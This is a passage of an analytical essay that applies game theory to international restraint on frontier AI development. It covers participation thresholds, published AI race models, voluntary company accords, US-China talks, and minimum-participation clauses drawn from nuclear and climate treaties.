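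The remaining view is that one state acting alone could be enough. Scher and colleagues include among existing strategies that of racing ahead while slowing opponents, and cite an essay by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as an example. The first state to build a very powerful system might use it to defend itself against later ones, or to stop rivals from building them. Bessent made a more modest version of this argument when he said that America's lead was its best defence against dangerous Chinese models. On this view, the leader's safest course is to go faster, and it does not need anyone else to show restraint.

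The case looks strong judged by chips, because the American share is enormous and, if Epoch AI is right about Huawei, China will find it hard to catch up. It looks weaker judged by models, because a lead of a few months leaves little time to build a decisive system and make sure that it is safe. The leader would also have to know how to control the system, or the race may produce the disaster it was meant to prevent. Scher and colleagues argue that even a safe system might be unable to defend against every attack, because some attacks, perhaps including those with biological weapons, are much cheaper than the defence.

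### Who is bound by anything today?

The most prominent commitments in the United States come from companies. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the Trump administration's preferred name for AI. The one-page text calls for four layers of controls and audits, including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards, according to Basu (2026) in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and it leaves room for later laws. It creates no legal obligations, as Kanchwala (2026) points out in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*.

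The signatories have since agreed that each will form an internal safety team and hire an outside auditor by the end of 2026, and have minimum standards for its internal controls by the end of January 2027, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, takes part in its place. If the companies keep their word, outsiders will learn more about how they manage risk. But the accord covers only safety standards and doesn't limit what anyone may build.

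The accord's coverage is also narrow. All six companies are American, so it includes no Chinese developers. It also leaves out Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle, three of the five companies that own most of the world's AI computing power. The accord might be enough if sound precautions at the leading American companies could avert the harm, but it would not be enough if every frontier developer had to stop.

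The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks if they offer those models in the EU, even if the developer is American or Chinese. The Act presumes that a model is in this category if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. It does not ban training above that threshold, whereas Scher and colleagues would prohibit training at a tenth of that level.

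The nearest thing to an agreement between states on AI risk is the arrangement between the United States and China, which agreed in September 2026 to hold a regular dialogue on AI and set up a channel for reporting serious incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it is unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said before the November summit that the two sides also expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. The dialogue includes no commitment to slow AI development, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026). *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Trump had said in September he was reluctant to add new guardrails because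 he wanted to preserve America's lead.

The understanding on military AI comes closer to restraint, because each side would give up the option of letting AI launch a major operation on its own. But according to Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government has explained how the understanding will work. In the week of the summit, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in foreign data centres that Chinese companies rent.

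## Does threshold uncertainty weaken the incentive to restrain AI?

A government with no idea how many states would have to restrain AI might treat every number as equally likely. Suppose ten states can each build a dangerous system, and the participation threshold is equally likely to be any number from one to ten. If too few hold back, a catastrophe may follow in which every state loses 100. A state that holds back gives up 2.

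However many of the others hold back, one more participant has a one-in-ten chance of being pivotal. If a state puts the chance of catastrophe without enough restraint at q, holding back saves it an average of

0.1 × q × 100 = 10q.

That covers the cost of 2 only if q is at least 20 percent. A state that knew it was pivotal would hold back even if q were as low as 2 percent.

| Cost of restraint | Belief needed if the threshold is anywhere from one to ten | Belief needed if the state knows it is pivotal |
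|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 percent | 0.5 percent |
| 1 | 10 percent | 1 percent |
| 2 | 20 percent | 2 percent |
| 5 | 50 percent | 5 percent |
| 12 | never holds back | 12 percent |

The right-hand column also shows when restraint by all ten is best for the group. If all ten put the danger at 15 percent and restraint means giving up 2, they all go ahead. Each can then expect to lose 15, when each would have given up only 2 if all had shown restraint. Ruling out three of the ten possible thresholds could change this, because a state's chance of being pivotal could then reach one in seven and its average saving 2.1.

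The belief each state needs rises with the number of states, as the critical risk does in the model by Fernández Domingos and colleagues. It is 20 percent with ten states, 40 percent with twenty and 100 percent with fifty. Doubt about whether restraint can work at all also raises it. If there is a one-in-four chance that even restraint by all ten states could not prevent the catastrophe, each needs a belief of 27 percent instead of 20.

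### The case that uncertainty strengthens restraint

Many people who call for restraint think the loss would be far more than 50 times what a state gives up by holding back. If losing control of AI meant human extinction, a state might count the loss as 10,000 instead of 100. It would then hold back even if it put the danger at only 0.2 percent. Uncertainty about the threshold would raise participation, as it does in McBride's model when the stakes are high. If the states knew the threshold was five, only five would hold back, but all ten would if it could be any number up to ten.

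Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the usual reasons for racing to build superintelligence are also reasons not to. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, a race to build it could provoke a war between great powers and raise the risk of losing control of it. States that put survival first should therefore prefer mutual restraint if they can trust one another. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, add that the winner might not gain a decisive advantage.

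*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each choose between pausing and racing. Winning safely is worth 1. A state that races is more likely to win, but if it wins, there is a 15 percent chance that it loses control of its system, in which case both states lose C. The table applies the paper's formulas to two equally capable states to show how large C would have to be to deter racing.

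| | C above which a state pauses if its rival pauses | C above which it pauses even if its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| The loser gets nothing, and capability largely decides the race | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| The loser gets nothing, and luck matters more | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| The loser gets 0.3, and capability largely decides the race | 0.8 | 5.9 |

In the top row, both states race if C is below 1.6, and both pause if C is above 8.9. Between those values, each wants to do what the other does. Extinction is plausibly more than nine times as bad as winning is good. If so, C is above 8.9, and both states would pause without needing trust or a treaty.

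If one state is far more capable than the other, it may pause while its rival races. Suppose the leader would win 90 percent of the time if both states made the same choice, and the other assumptions are those of the top row. The leader then pauses whatever its rival does if C is above about 1, but the laggard joins it only if C is above 3.7, so between these values only the laggard races.

In this model, a pause means developing AI with full precautions, and one of the two states still ends up with a safe superintelligence. A halt lasting decades would give neither state a superintelligence in that time, so it may be harder to sustain than these figures suggest. The luck in the second row makes racing less attractive because the faster state is less sure to win. Threshold uncertainty has a different effect, since it makes restraint less certain to bring safety.

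*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, a 2025 paper that considers how safeguards built into chips could support an agreement, reaches a similarly hopeful result. It suggests that winning an AI race would be worth at most about 1.5 times as much to a state as cooperation. With parameters that the paper considers reasonable, defecting would look rational to a state only if its odds of winning were at least 3 to 1.

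### When a vast loss makes no difference

However large a loss would be, it gives a state no reason to hold back if the state's restraint has no chance of averting it. Restraint always has some chance of averting the loss in the ten-state example, but it has none in a weakest-link problem when the state is sure that a rival will go ahead.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a "suicide region" in which rational competitors deploy a dangerous technology even though they expect it to do more harm than good. In its model, a greater risk of catastrophe widens the gap between the point at which competitors deploy and the point that would be best for society. Roussel and colleagues' result points the other way, largely because the two models make different assumptions about what a state can achieve alone. In their model, a state that pauses still has some chance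 of beating a reckless rival and building a safe system instead, so its choice always affects the danger.

### What do governments believe?

Even a state that can make a difference has to believe in the danger before it will restrain AI. Roussel and colleagues think governments increasingly do. They point to the Bletchley Declaration of 2023, in which 28 countries, including the United States and China, raised concerns about catastrophic harm from frontier AI. They also cite President Biden's executive order of the same year, which required developers to share safety test results, and the national safety institutes that followed.

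This evidence is dated. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and his more recent signals are mixed, since he is reluctant to add guardrails but has agreed to the dialogue with China. Pressure from inside the industry has grown. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reports that the heads of several leading American AI companies have backed slowing development so that safety research can catch up, and that more than 1,300 computer scientists have asked the US government to support an international effort to make this possible.

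Neither Washington nor Beijing appears to have said how likely it thinks a catastrophe is, so there is no way to tell whether either government's estimate is above or below 20 percent. Their behaviour does not reveal their estimates, because a government that goes ahead may doubt the danger or may find the drawbacks of restraint too great, and it could go ahead even if its estimate were fairly high. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable.

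Governments may also disagree about the danger. Suppose five of the ten states put it at 30 percent and the other five at 10 percent. If all ten shared the average estimate of 20 percent, it would be just high enough for all of them to hold back. With the split, only the first five hold back, and there is an even chance that five are too few. Disagreement can help when the average is lower. If five states put the danger at 25 percent and five at 5 percent, half of them hold back, whereas none would if all ten put it at 15 percent.

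The more worried states could pay the others to join. A state that puts the danger at 10 percent expects restraint to save it 1 and cost it 2, so a payment of 1 is enough to bring it in. Each state that puts the danger at 30 percent gains 3 from one more participant and should be glad to pay. But such payments give every government a reason to understate its worry.

### Distant losses and unknown odds

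A government makes sacrifices for restraint now to avert a loss that may be years away. If it discounts the future at 5 percent a year, it needs a belief of 23 percent to justify restraint when the catastrophe would come in three years, 33 percent for ten years and 53 percent for twenty. This objection is therefore weaker for AI than for the climate if dangerous systems are close, but stronger for politicians who care mainly about the next election. Roussel and colleagues leave that last complication to future work.

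Fudenberg and Koh find a similar effect in their model of two competing firms. Safety research advances at a steady rate, g, as a fraction of the firms' top speed. A disaster that would end both firms' profits is possible only while the more advanced firm is ahead of safety. A firm's profits grow at rate α as its own technology advances and shrink at rate β as its rival's does. If the hazard, λ, is constant whenever technology is ahead of safety, keeping pace with safety is better for both firms than racing forever if

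λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β).

With g = 0.5, α = 0.3 and β = 0.2, the hazard has to be at least 0.05, or roughly 5 percent a year, for pacing to be best for both firms together. Even then, competition may lead them to race. At low hazards only racing is an equilibrium, at intermediate hazards either can be, and at high hazards only pacing can be. The more heavily firms discount the future, the easier racing is to sustain and the harder pacing is.

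Governments also do not know the odds, and the effect of this depends on what is ambiguous. Ambiguity about the danger favours restraint. For example, a very cautious state might judge each option by its worst possible outcome. If it thinks the chance of catastrophe could be anywhere from 5 to 45 percent, it acts as if the figure were 45 percent and holds back.

Ambiguity about the threshold usually has the opposite effect. If the threshold could be any number from one to ten and a state has no idea of the odds, an extremely cautious state will plan for the worst case, in which all ten must hold back. Its own restraint is then wasted unless the other nine hold back too. But if they do, it will join them, even if it puts the danger at only 2 percent. Extreme caution thus turns the ten-state example into a Stag Hunt. Real governments are unlikely to be this cautious, and the laboratory evidence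 on unknown odds is too weak to show how cautious they would be.

### When rivals gain from a state's restraint

So far, each state has lost the same 2 by holding back, whatever the others did. This is a reasonable simplification for climate policy, where a country that keeps polluting may gain some trade from those that stop but is unlikely to gain power over them. AI is different if it brings military or economic dominance. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on LessWrong, sums up the usual argument for going ahead: if we don't build it, they will, and that would be worse.

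A state that holds back may lose in two ways. It falls behind each state that goes ahead, which costs it d apiece. It also gives up the lead it could have had over each state that holds back, which would have been worth g apiece. If k of the other nine hold back and restraint has an ordinary cost of b, the total cost is

c(k) = b + d(9 − k) + gk.

The cost falls as more states join if d is larger than g, and rises if g is larger than d. The table shows both cases with b = 1.

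| Others who hold back | Cost if states mainly fear falling behind (d = 0.5, g = 0) | Cost if they mainly want to get ahead (d = 0, g = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.5 | 1 |
| 3 | 4 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 3 | 3.5 |
| 7 | 2 | 4.5 |
| 9 | 1 | 5.5 |

Suppose every state puts the danger at one in three, so that restraint saves each about 3.3. If the states mainly fear falling behind, each joins once at least five others have, so either all ten hold back or none do. Promises made no difference in the original example, but they matter again here because each additional participant reduces what the others lose by holding back.

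If states mainly want to get ahead, the first few join readily but the sixth refuses. That leaves five restraining AI, with an even chance that five are too few. Each new member makes staying out more tempting for the others, since the last holdout would have no competitors.

Which case is closer to the truth depends partly on the technology, since g is large if being the only state with advanced AI would bring lasting dominance and small if the lead would be brief or hard to use. It also depends on what the members do. A coalition that denies chips to outsiders, as Scher and colleagues propose, makes going ahead less rewarding, so states can give up less by holding back as the coalition grows. One agreement may also have both effects. A deal between the United States and China would remove each one's greatest fear, but it could tempt a third state to go ahead when it had no hope of winning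 while they were racing.

Some company leaders describe their situation as the first case. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in January 2026 that he thought he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. Such statements are easy to make, and neither man speaks for a government.

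*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) gives a two-country example closer to the second case, with numbers chosen for illustration. The chance of catastrophe is 10 percent if both countries pause, 20 percent if one goes ahead and 40 percent if both do. After counting this risk, a country gains 0.7 by going ahead if its rival pauses, but only 0.4 if its rival goes ahead too. Each would earn 2.5 if both paused and 1 if both went ahead, so this is a prisoner's dilemma.

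A pause also becomes riskier for the leader the longer it lasts. In Gan's main scenario, the follower is six months behind but needs twelve months to catch a leader that stops, because most of its progress comes from learning what the leader has already done. As the follower accumulates chips during a mutual pause, its catch-up time falls to 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 months after two, so the leader has less and less time to respond to cheating. At the monitoring costs Gan assumes, an agreement can hold for about 19 months, or almost 32 if monitoring costs half as much.

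Gan's simulations also show how much the number of states needed can depend on whether the first country to finish can end the danger from the other. Assuming it can, the chance of catastrophe is 80 percent if both countries race, 29 percent if only the leader pauses for a year and 27 percent if both do, so one state's restraint appears to be almost enough. Without that assumption, even a mutual pause of two years leaves the risk at 79 percent.

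### What the AI race models treat as uncertain

In the best-known model of an AI race, extra competitors weaken restraint much as a wide range of thresholds does. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams that differ in capability and choose how many precautions to take. Precautions slow a team down. The first team to finish determines the outcome for everyone, so a team's precautions matter only if it wins. When nobody knows who is ahead, each team has a 1/n chance of winning, so precautions become less worthwhile as n grows.

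Armstrong and colleagues also vary what the teams know. The table applies their formulas to the case where a rival's success is as bad as a disaster and capabilities vary by up to twice what a team could gain by dropping all precautions.

| Chance of disaster | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody knows any team's capability | 0 percent | 60 percent |
| Each team knows only its own | 33 percent | 67 percent |
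| Every team knows all of them | 42 percent | 67 percent |

In this race, teams are safer when they don't know where they or their rivals stand. A team that knows a rival is close behind has a strong incentive to cut corners, while a team without that information has only an average one. But not knowing the participation threshold can discourage restraint, so the effect of uncertainty on safety depends on what is uncertain.

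*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) extends this model to a race between two states in which luck can also decide the winner. Public knowledge of both states' capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only if a small lead nearly guarantees victory. Otherwise it is safer, because states compete less when they know one is far ahead.

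Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider a case where the loser's precautions matter as well as the winner's. Each state then takes fewer precautions, since it gets only part of the benefit from its own. If both states' precautions count equally, losing to a rival is 90 percent as bad as a disaster, and neither state knows its capability, their formula implies that each takes 55 percent as many precautions as it would if only the winner's mattered. This figure doesn't apply if full precautions would have been worthwhile when only the winner's mattered.

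*Racing to Ruin* comes closer to threshold uncertainty. In its model, disaster strikes when the more advanced of two firms crosses a technological threshold that neither can see, so both must stop to remove the danger. Stopping is permanent. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes past the point where it would stop even if its rival's technology stood still. If firms learn of a stop too slowly, racing until disaster strikes can be an equilibrium. It is the only kind of equilibrium if the firms trust too little in their rival's rationality. When trust is moderate, learning of a stop sooner can even do harm, because it makes each firm more inclined to wait for proof that the other has stopped.

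*The Tragedy of the AI Commons* (LaCroix and Mohseni, 2020) varies the participation threshold, but everyone in the model knows what it is. AI researchers decide whether to follow ethical norms, and if too small a share of a group does so, its members may lose some of what they have. In simulations, cooperation spreads more easily when groups are small, following the norms requires little sacrifice, people think failure would cause large losses, and success requires only a small share of the group.

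Researchers at RAND have built other models. The model in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, includes states' beliefs about costs and about how soon artificial general intelligence will arrive, according to Roussel and colleagues. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) adds risks that accumulate during the race and finds that they could create conditions for cooperation.

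| Model | What it varies | Whose restraint matters |
|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | Knowledge of capability, number of teams, hostility | The winner's |
| Emery-Xu and colleagues | Knowledge of capability, role of luck | The winner's, or both states' |
| Roussel and colleagues | Size of the loss, value of winning, role of luck, gap in capability | The winner's |
| Fudenberg and Koh, on pacing | Hazard, discounting, delay before rivals see progress | The more advanced firm's |
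| Fudenberg and Koh, on stopping | Speed of news, trust | Both firms' |
| Gan | Time to respond, cost of monitoring | Each country's, by a known amount |
| LaCroix and Mohseni | Cost, perceived risk, group size, required share | A known share of the group's |

No published model or experiment appears to vary how uncertain states are about the number of them that must take part in restraining AI. Fernández Domingos and colleagues model an unknown threshold and mention AI as a possible application, but in their model the cost of cooperating does not depend on what others do. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) puts people into a simplified race, but it varies the risk they face rather than the number who must hold back.

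A rough calculation with LaCroix and Mohseni's model suggests that hiding the threshold might discourage cooperation when it is expensive but encourage it when it is cheap. The calculation assumes groups of ten that expect to lose half their wealth if they fail, and it ignores the model's random changes in behaviour. If everyone knows that five must cooperate, some cooperation can persist as long as it costs each cooperator less than 13 percent of their wealth. If every threshold from one to ten is equally likely, that limit drops to 5 percent. Below 5 percent, everyone does better by cooperating when the threshold is unknown, whereas a population that knows it is five can remain stuck with no cooperation.

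The closest thing to a direct test is a comparison that Conitzer (2026) makes for another purpose in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*. In recursive self-improvement, AI systems design better AI systems, which then design better ones still. Each of two players gains 1 by starting such a process. In one version, the risks add up, so each process causes expected damage of 0.75 to each player. In another, a single process causes expected damage of 1.5 to each player and a second adds nothing. Two processes do the same damage in both versions, but the first game is a prisoner's dilemma, while in the second each player wants to hold back if the other does.

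The payoffs are the same as under threshold uncertainty, although Conitzer does not describe them that way. The first version is equivalent to a game with even odds that one player or both must hold back. The second is equivalent to one in which the players know that both must. The cost-to-stake ratio is two thirds, so a player holds back when it is certain to be pivotal but not when it has only an even chance of being pivotal. If the damage from two processes doubles to 3, the ratio falls to one third, and both players hold back even when they do not know whether one would be enough.

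## Can treaty rules replace an unknown threshold with a known one?

A treaty's entry-into-force clause sets the number of states, k, that must ratify before the treaty takes effect. States can choose k, although they cannot choose how many of them must hold back to avert a catastrophe. If fewer than k states ratify, the treaty binds nobody, and those that have ratified give up nothing. Once k − 1 states have ratified, the next state's decision determines whether the treaty takes effect, even if nobody knows whether that state's restraint will determine whether the catastrophe is averted.

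Gerber, Neitzel and Wichardt (2012), in *Minimum Participation Rules for the Provision of Public Goods*, cite a count showing that almost all environmental treaties have a minimum participation clause.

### Choosing k for five states

Suppose again that the threshold for five states is equally likely to be 2, 3 or 4, that each state loses 10 if the disaster happens, and that restraint costs 4.5, so c/v is 0.45. As before, nobody joins without a clause. The table shows what happens if exactly k states ratify.

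| k | Chance of averting the disaster | Expected loss of a member | Expected loss of an outsider | Total for all five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No treaty | 0 | – | 10 | 50 |
| 2 | 1/3 | 11.2 | 6.7 | 42.3 |
| 3 | 2/3 | 7.8 | 3.3 | 30.2 |
| 4 | 1 | 4.5 | 0 | 18 |
| 5 | 1 | 4.5 | – | 22.5 |

With k = 2, the two members would be worse off than with no treaty, so nobody ratifies. With k = 3, the treaty is worth joining, but it fails one time in three. With k = 4, it always works, and the fifth state is protected without contributing. With k = 5, it also always works, but every state has a veto and can ask for something in return for its signature.

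In general, a treaty is worth joining if

F(k) ≥ c/v,

where F(k) is the probability that the threshold is k or lower. Without a clause, the test used f(x), the probability that the threshold is exactly x. The clause ties k decisions together, so each state compares its own cost with the whole reduction in risk that the k members achieve. Widening the range makes every f(x) small, but F(k) can still be large if k is high enough.

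In the earlier example with ten states, restraint costs 2 and the catastrophe costs 100. Without a clause, a state needs to put the danger at 20 percent or more for restraint to be worthwhile. With a clause, it should ratify at 2 percent if the treaty needs all ten states, 2.5 percent if it needs eight, and 4 percent if it needs five.

States also have to agree on k. Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice, in *Endogenous minimum participation in international environmental treaties*, model the choice of k as part of the negotiation and find that states can settle on a clause that requires only some of them to join. The five states have good reason to do the same, because each expects to lose 3.6 with k = 4, if all are equally likely to be the one left out, and 4.5 with k = 5.

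### Would three states really give up without a fourth?

The clause with k = 4 works only if the fourth state believes that the other three will not restrain themselves without it. This belief is correct if each state decides alone after the treaty fails, because a state that saw two others holding back would have to give up 4.5 to save only 3.3. The uncertainty that prevents restraint without a treaty therefore also makes it credible that states will abandon restraint if the treaty fails. If each state had to give up only 3, four states could sustain restraint without a treaty, so a fifth state would not believe that they would abandon it under a clause requiring all five.

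But the three could sign a new treaty with k = 3, which would lower each one's expected loss from 10 to 7.8. A fourth state that expects this will refuse to ratify the original treaty, since it would lose 4.5 inside that treaty and only 3.3 outside the new one. The threat is therefore stronger when replacing the treaty would take years than when the others have a substitute ready. If restraint itself meant a loss of more than 6.7 for each state, a treaty of three would not be worth having, and the threat would be believable even if the states could renegotiate immediately. The threat is least believable with k = 5, because the other four can be completely safe without the fifth.

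### Leaving after the treaty is in force

The clause makes a state pivotal when it joins, but not afterwards. If four states have ratified and one leaves while the others continue their restraint, its expected loss falls from 4.5 to 3.3, and each remaining member's rises to 7.8. A second state would then do better to leave too, and then a third, until no state is exercising restraint.

To prevent this, the clause must also make the treaty lapse if membership falls below four. A state that leaves would then bring back the disaster and lose 10. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty does not end merely because its membership has fallen below the number needed for entry into force, unless the treaty provides for this.

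A release clause has its own drawbacks. One departure ends everyone's restraint, and the same three states that might have signed a smaller treaty before might sign one afterwards. The clause also does nothing about a state that stays in the treaty and cheats, unless the others find out.

### Strict and lenient rules in the laboratory

Gerber and colleagues tested different values of k with 196 students in Hamburg, who played ten rounds in groups of four. In each round, each player had 20 units, and every unit contributed gave each player in the group 0.4 units. Without further rules, this is a prisoner's dilemma. Before contributing, players could join an institution that made its members contribute all 20 units, but it took effect only if at least k players joined.

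If all four joined, each earned 32. If three joined and the fourth contributed nothing, each member earned 24 and the outsider earned 44. If nobody contributed, each earned 20. As in the five-state example, a smaller coalition was worth forming, but everybody would rather have been outside it. In a third version of the game, k began at 4 and dropped to 3 if the first attempt failed.

| | k = 4 | k = 3 | k = 4, then 3 |
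|---|---|---|---|
| Institution formed | 57 percent | 44 percent | 53 percent |
| With all four players | 57 percent | 9 percent | 35 percent |
| With three players | – | 35 percent | 18 percent |
| Average contribution | 13.6 | 9.3 | 12.4 |

Players were less willing to join when the group could manage without them, so the lenient rule did not produce more institutions even though it needed fewer volunteers. The differences in how often institutions formed are not statistically significant, but contributions were significantly lower with k = 3 than in the other two versions.

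The third version resembles the situation in which three states might sign a substitute treaty. All four players joined less often than when k stayed at 4, though the difference is only weakly significant. Lowering k after a failed first attempt also worked poorly, with groups forming institutions less often than those that had played with k = 3 from the start. Gerber and colleagues suggest that players took the failure as a sign that someone in the group meant to free-ride.

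The results favour strict rules partly because in this game every player's contribution was worth having. In the five-state example, the fifth participant adds nothing. McEvoy, Cherry and Stranlund (2011), in *The Endogenous Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods*, predict that players who care only about their earnings will vote for the efficient k in such a case and then form the coalition. McEvoy's experiments in *Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Agreements* support this prediction only when the efficient coalition includes everyone. When it needed only some of the players, they often deliberately blocked coalitions that would have made them better off, perhaps because they objected to the free rider. Four of the five states might likewise refuse the treaty with k = 4 and insist on k = 5, which would add nothing to their own costs but 4.5 to the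 fifth state's.

Unanimity is also much easier to reach among four students than among dozens of governments. If four players succeed 57 percent of the time and each decides independently, each joins with a probability of about 87 percent. At that rate, 44 players would all join about once in 500 attempts. Even at 95 percent, they would all join only one time in ten.

### Forty-four named states

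The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which bans all nuclear explosions, takes effect 180 days after the last of 44 listed states ratifies it (Peace and Health Blog, *30 years later the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT)*, 2026). The negotiators were unsure whose restraint mattered, so they listed every state whose restraint plausibly might. The list consists of states that took part in the negotiations in 1996 and had nuclear power or research reactors, so it includes Peru and Bangladesh as well as the nuclear-armed states.

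The treaty is still not in force thirty years after the UN General Assembly adopted it. After Tonga ratified in July 2026, the treaty had 188 signatures and 179 ratifications, but it still lacked nine of the 44 ratifications it needs to enter into force, according to CTBTO's *Tonga ratifies CTBT completing treaty universalisation* (2026). The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but not ratified, and India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed, according to The Korea Times's *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026). Russia, the ninth, revoked its ratification in 2023. The Russian government blames the United States for the delay, Kommersant reports in *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026).

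A shorter list would also have failed, because only two of the nine states that have nuclear weapons, Britain and France, have ratified. Most of the minor states on the list have ratified, and the holdouts are largely the states for which a test ban matters most.

Each holdout would be pivotal if the other eight ratified, but this has not persuaded them to ratify. One likely reason is that they lose little if the treaty fails. In the five-state example, a state that withholds its ratification loses 10. Here it keeps most of what the treaty offers, because nearly every state already refrains from testing. India and Pakistan last tested in 1998, and North Korea is the only state known to have tested since, most recently in 2017. The treaty's monitoring network is also already operating, with 307 of its planned 337 facilities certified. A reluctant government would therefore gain little more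 by ratifying, and would give up the legal option to test.

Governments may also be waiting for one another. Some have tied their ratification to that of the United States, as the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation noted in *CTBT At Fourteen* (2010). In the model, states have no reason to wait, because a state loses nothing by ratifying until the last state has joined. Real governments, however, have to win over opponents at home to ratify, and they lose bargaining power as soon as they do.

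The Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026) explains that the delay has held up on-site inspections, which can't begin until the treaty is in force. The United States accuses China of a very small test in June 2020, and the seismic data are inconclusive. Inspectors might have settled the matter. Instead, Donald Trump has threatened to resume American testing "on an equal basis". An AI agreement could avoid this mistake by starting inspections as soon as a few states ratify and requiring the high k only for the more burdensome limits.

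Entry into force would not bind members permanently either. A state may leave on six months' notice if it decides that "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its "supreme interests". Its exit would not release the others, but each could cite that exit as an extraordinary event to justify its own withdrawal.

### Counting emissions instead of naming states

The two main climate agreements avoided a list of names and required a share of emissions as well as a number of states.

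| | What had to happen before entry into force | Time from adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Kyoto Protocol, 1997 | 55 states ratify, including industrialised states with 55 percent of that group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions | 7 years and 2 months |
| Paris Agreement, 2015 | 55 states ratify that together produce 55 percent of global greenhouse gas emissions | Just under 11 months |
| Test-ban treaty, 1996 | 44 named states ratify | Not in force |

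Under Kyoto's rule, no single state had a veto at first. The treaty survived when the United States, with more than a third of the relevant emissions, rejected it in 2001, but the remaining states then needed Russia, which had about 17 percent, to reach the required 55 percent. Russia ratified in 2004, after the European Union had agreed to support its entry into the World Trade Organization. A treaty with a share-based clause can therefore survive one large state's refusal, but that refusal may give the next-largest state a veto.

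Paris entered into force quickly, mainly because each government chose its own target and so gave up little by joining. Neither the Kyoto nor the Paris entry-into-force clause was based on how much restraint would keep the climate safe. Both agreements resemble the treaty with k = 2 more than the one with k = 4, except that they demanded little enough for governments to join. Canada announced its withdrawal from Kyoto in 2011, and the United States has left Paris twice, most recently in January 2026, but both agreements remained in force and the withdrawals did not release the other members.

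### When is coordination enough?

Barrett has argued in the journal *Global Policy* that when uncertainty about a threshold is small, a treaty only has to help states coordinate on an agreement, but when the uncertainty is large, it needs enforcement that changes what states gain by leaving. Doruk İriş and Alessandro Tavoni draw the same distinction in a post for the LSE. Their remedies for large uncertainty include side payments, trade sanctions and minimum participation rules.

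The five-state example suggests that a minimum participation rule belongs only partly on that list. At a cost of 4.5, the states are outside the line. The rule turns the decision to join into a coordination problem, but the prisoner's dilemma returns once the treaty is in force, unless a state's exit releases the other members from their obligations or carries a penalty.

Nuclear arms control shows that restraint can be enforced without a court or sanctions. The moratorium on testing has lasted for decades without a treaty in force, plausibly because a major power that tested would lose the restraint of its rivals. UN disarmament chief Izumi Nakamitsu warned that resuming tests would risk "triggering reciprocal tests and an arms race", as Lederer (2026) reports in *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*. The moratorium therefore resembles a coordination game.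 It survived the North Korean tests, but few people expect it to survive an American one, so which state defects matters more than how many do. It also depends on states being able to see what their rivals do. The accusation against China shows how quickly doubt about a single event can weaken the moratorium, and a secret AI project might be harder to detect than an underground explosion.

In *Tipping Versus Cooperating to Supply a Public Good* (2017), Barrett and Dannenberg studied whether people would choose enforcement if they could. Dannenberg describes the design in *The Choice of Institutions to Solve Cooperation Problems* (2019). Groups of five repeatedly chose by majority vote which of two games they would all play. Each player then handed in either a red card, which helped the whole group, or a black one. The table shows a player's payoff.

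| Red cards from the other four | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game A, red | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| Game A, black | 5 | 7 | 9 | 11 | 13 |
| Game B, red | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| Game B, black | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Costly game B, red | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| Costly game B, black | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Game A is a prisoner's dilemma because playing black always pays 3 more than playing red. Game B removes what a free rider would gain from the others, so playing red pays better once two others do so. Some groups had to choose between game A and the costly version of game B, in which the added cost represents the expense of monitoring, police and courts. In that version, playing red pays better only once three others do so, and full cooperation brings 8 instead of 10, which is still more than the 5 that selfish players would end up with in game A.

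Dannenberg's talk also covers about 38 experiments in which people choose their own rules. Groups that adopt cooperative rules almost always do better than groups without them, especially if the rules make cooperation an equilibrium, as game B does. But many groups fail to adopt them, and their choice depends strongly on what the rules cost and how much free-riding they still allow. More groups adopted the rules as they gained experience when a vote bound the whole group, but participation did not rise over time when individuals decided for themselves whether to join, as states do.

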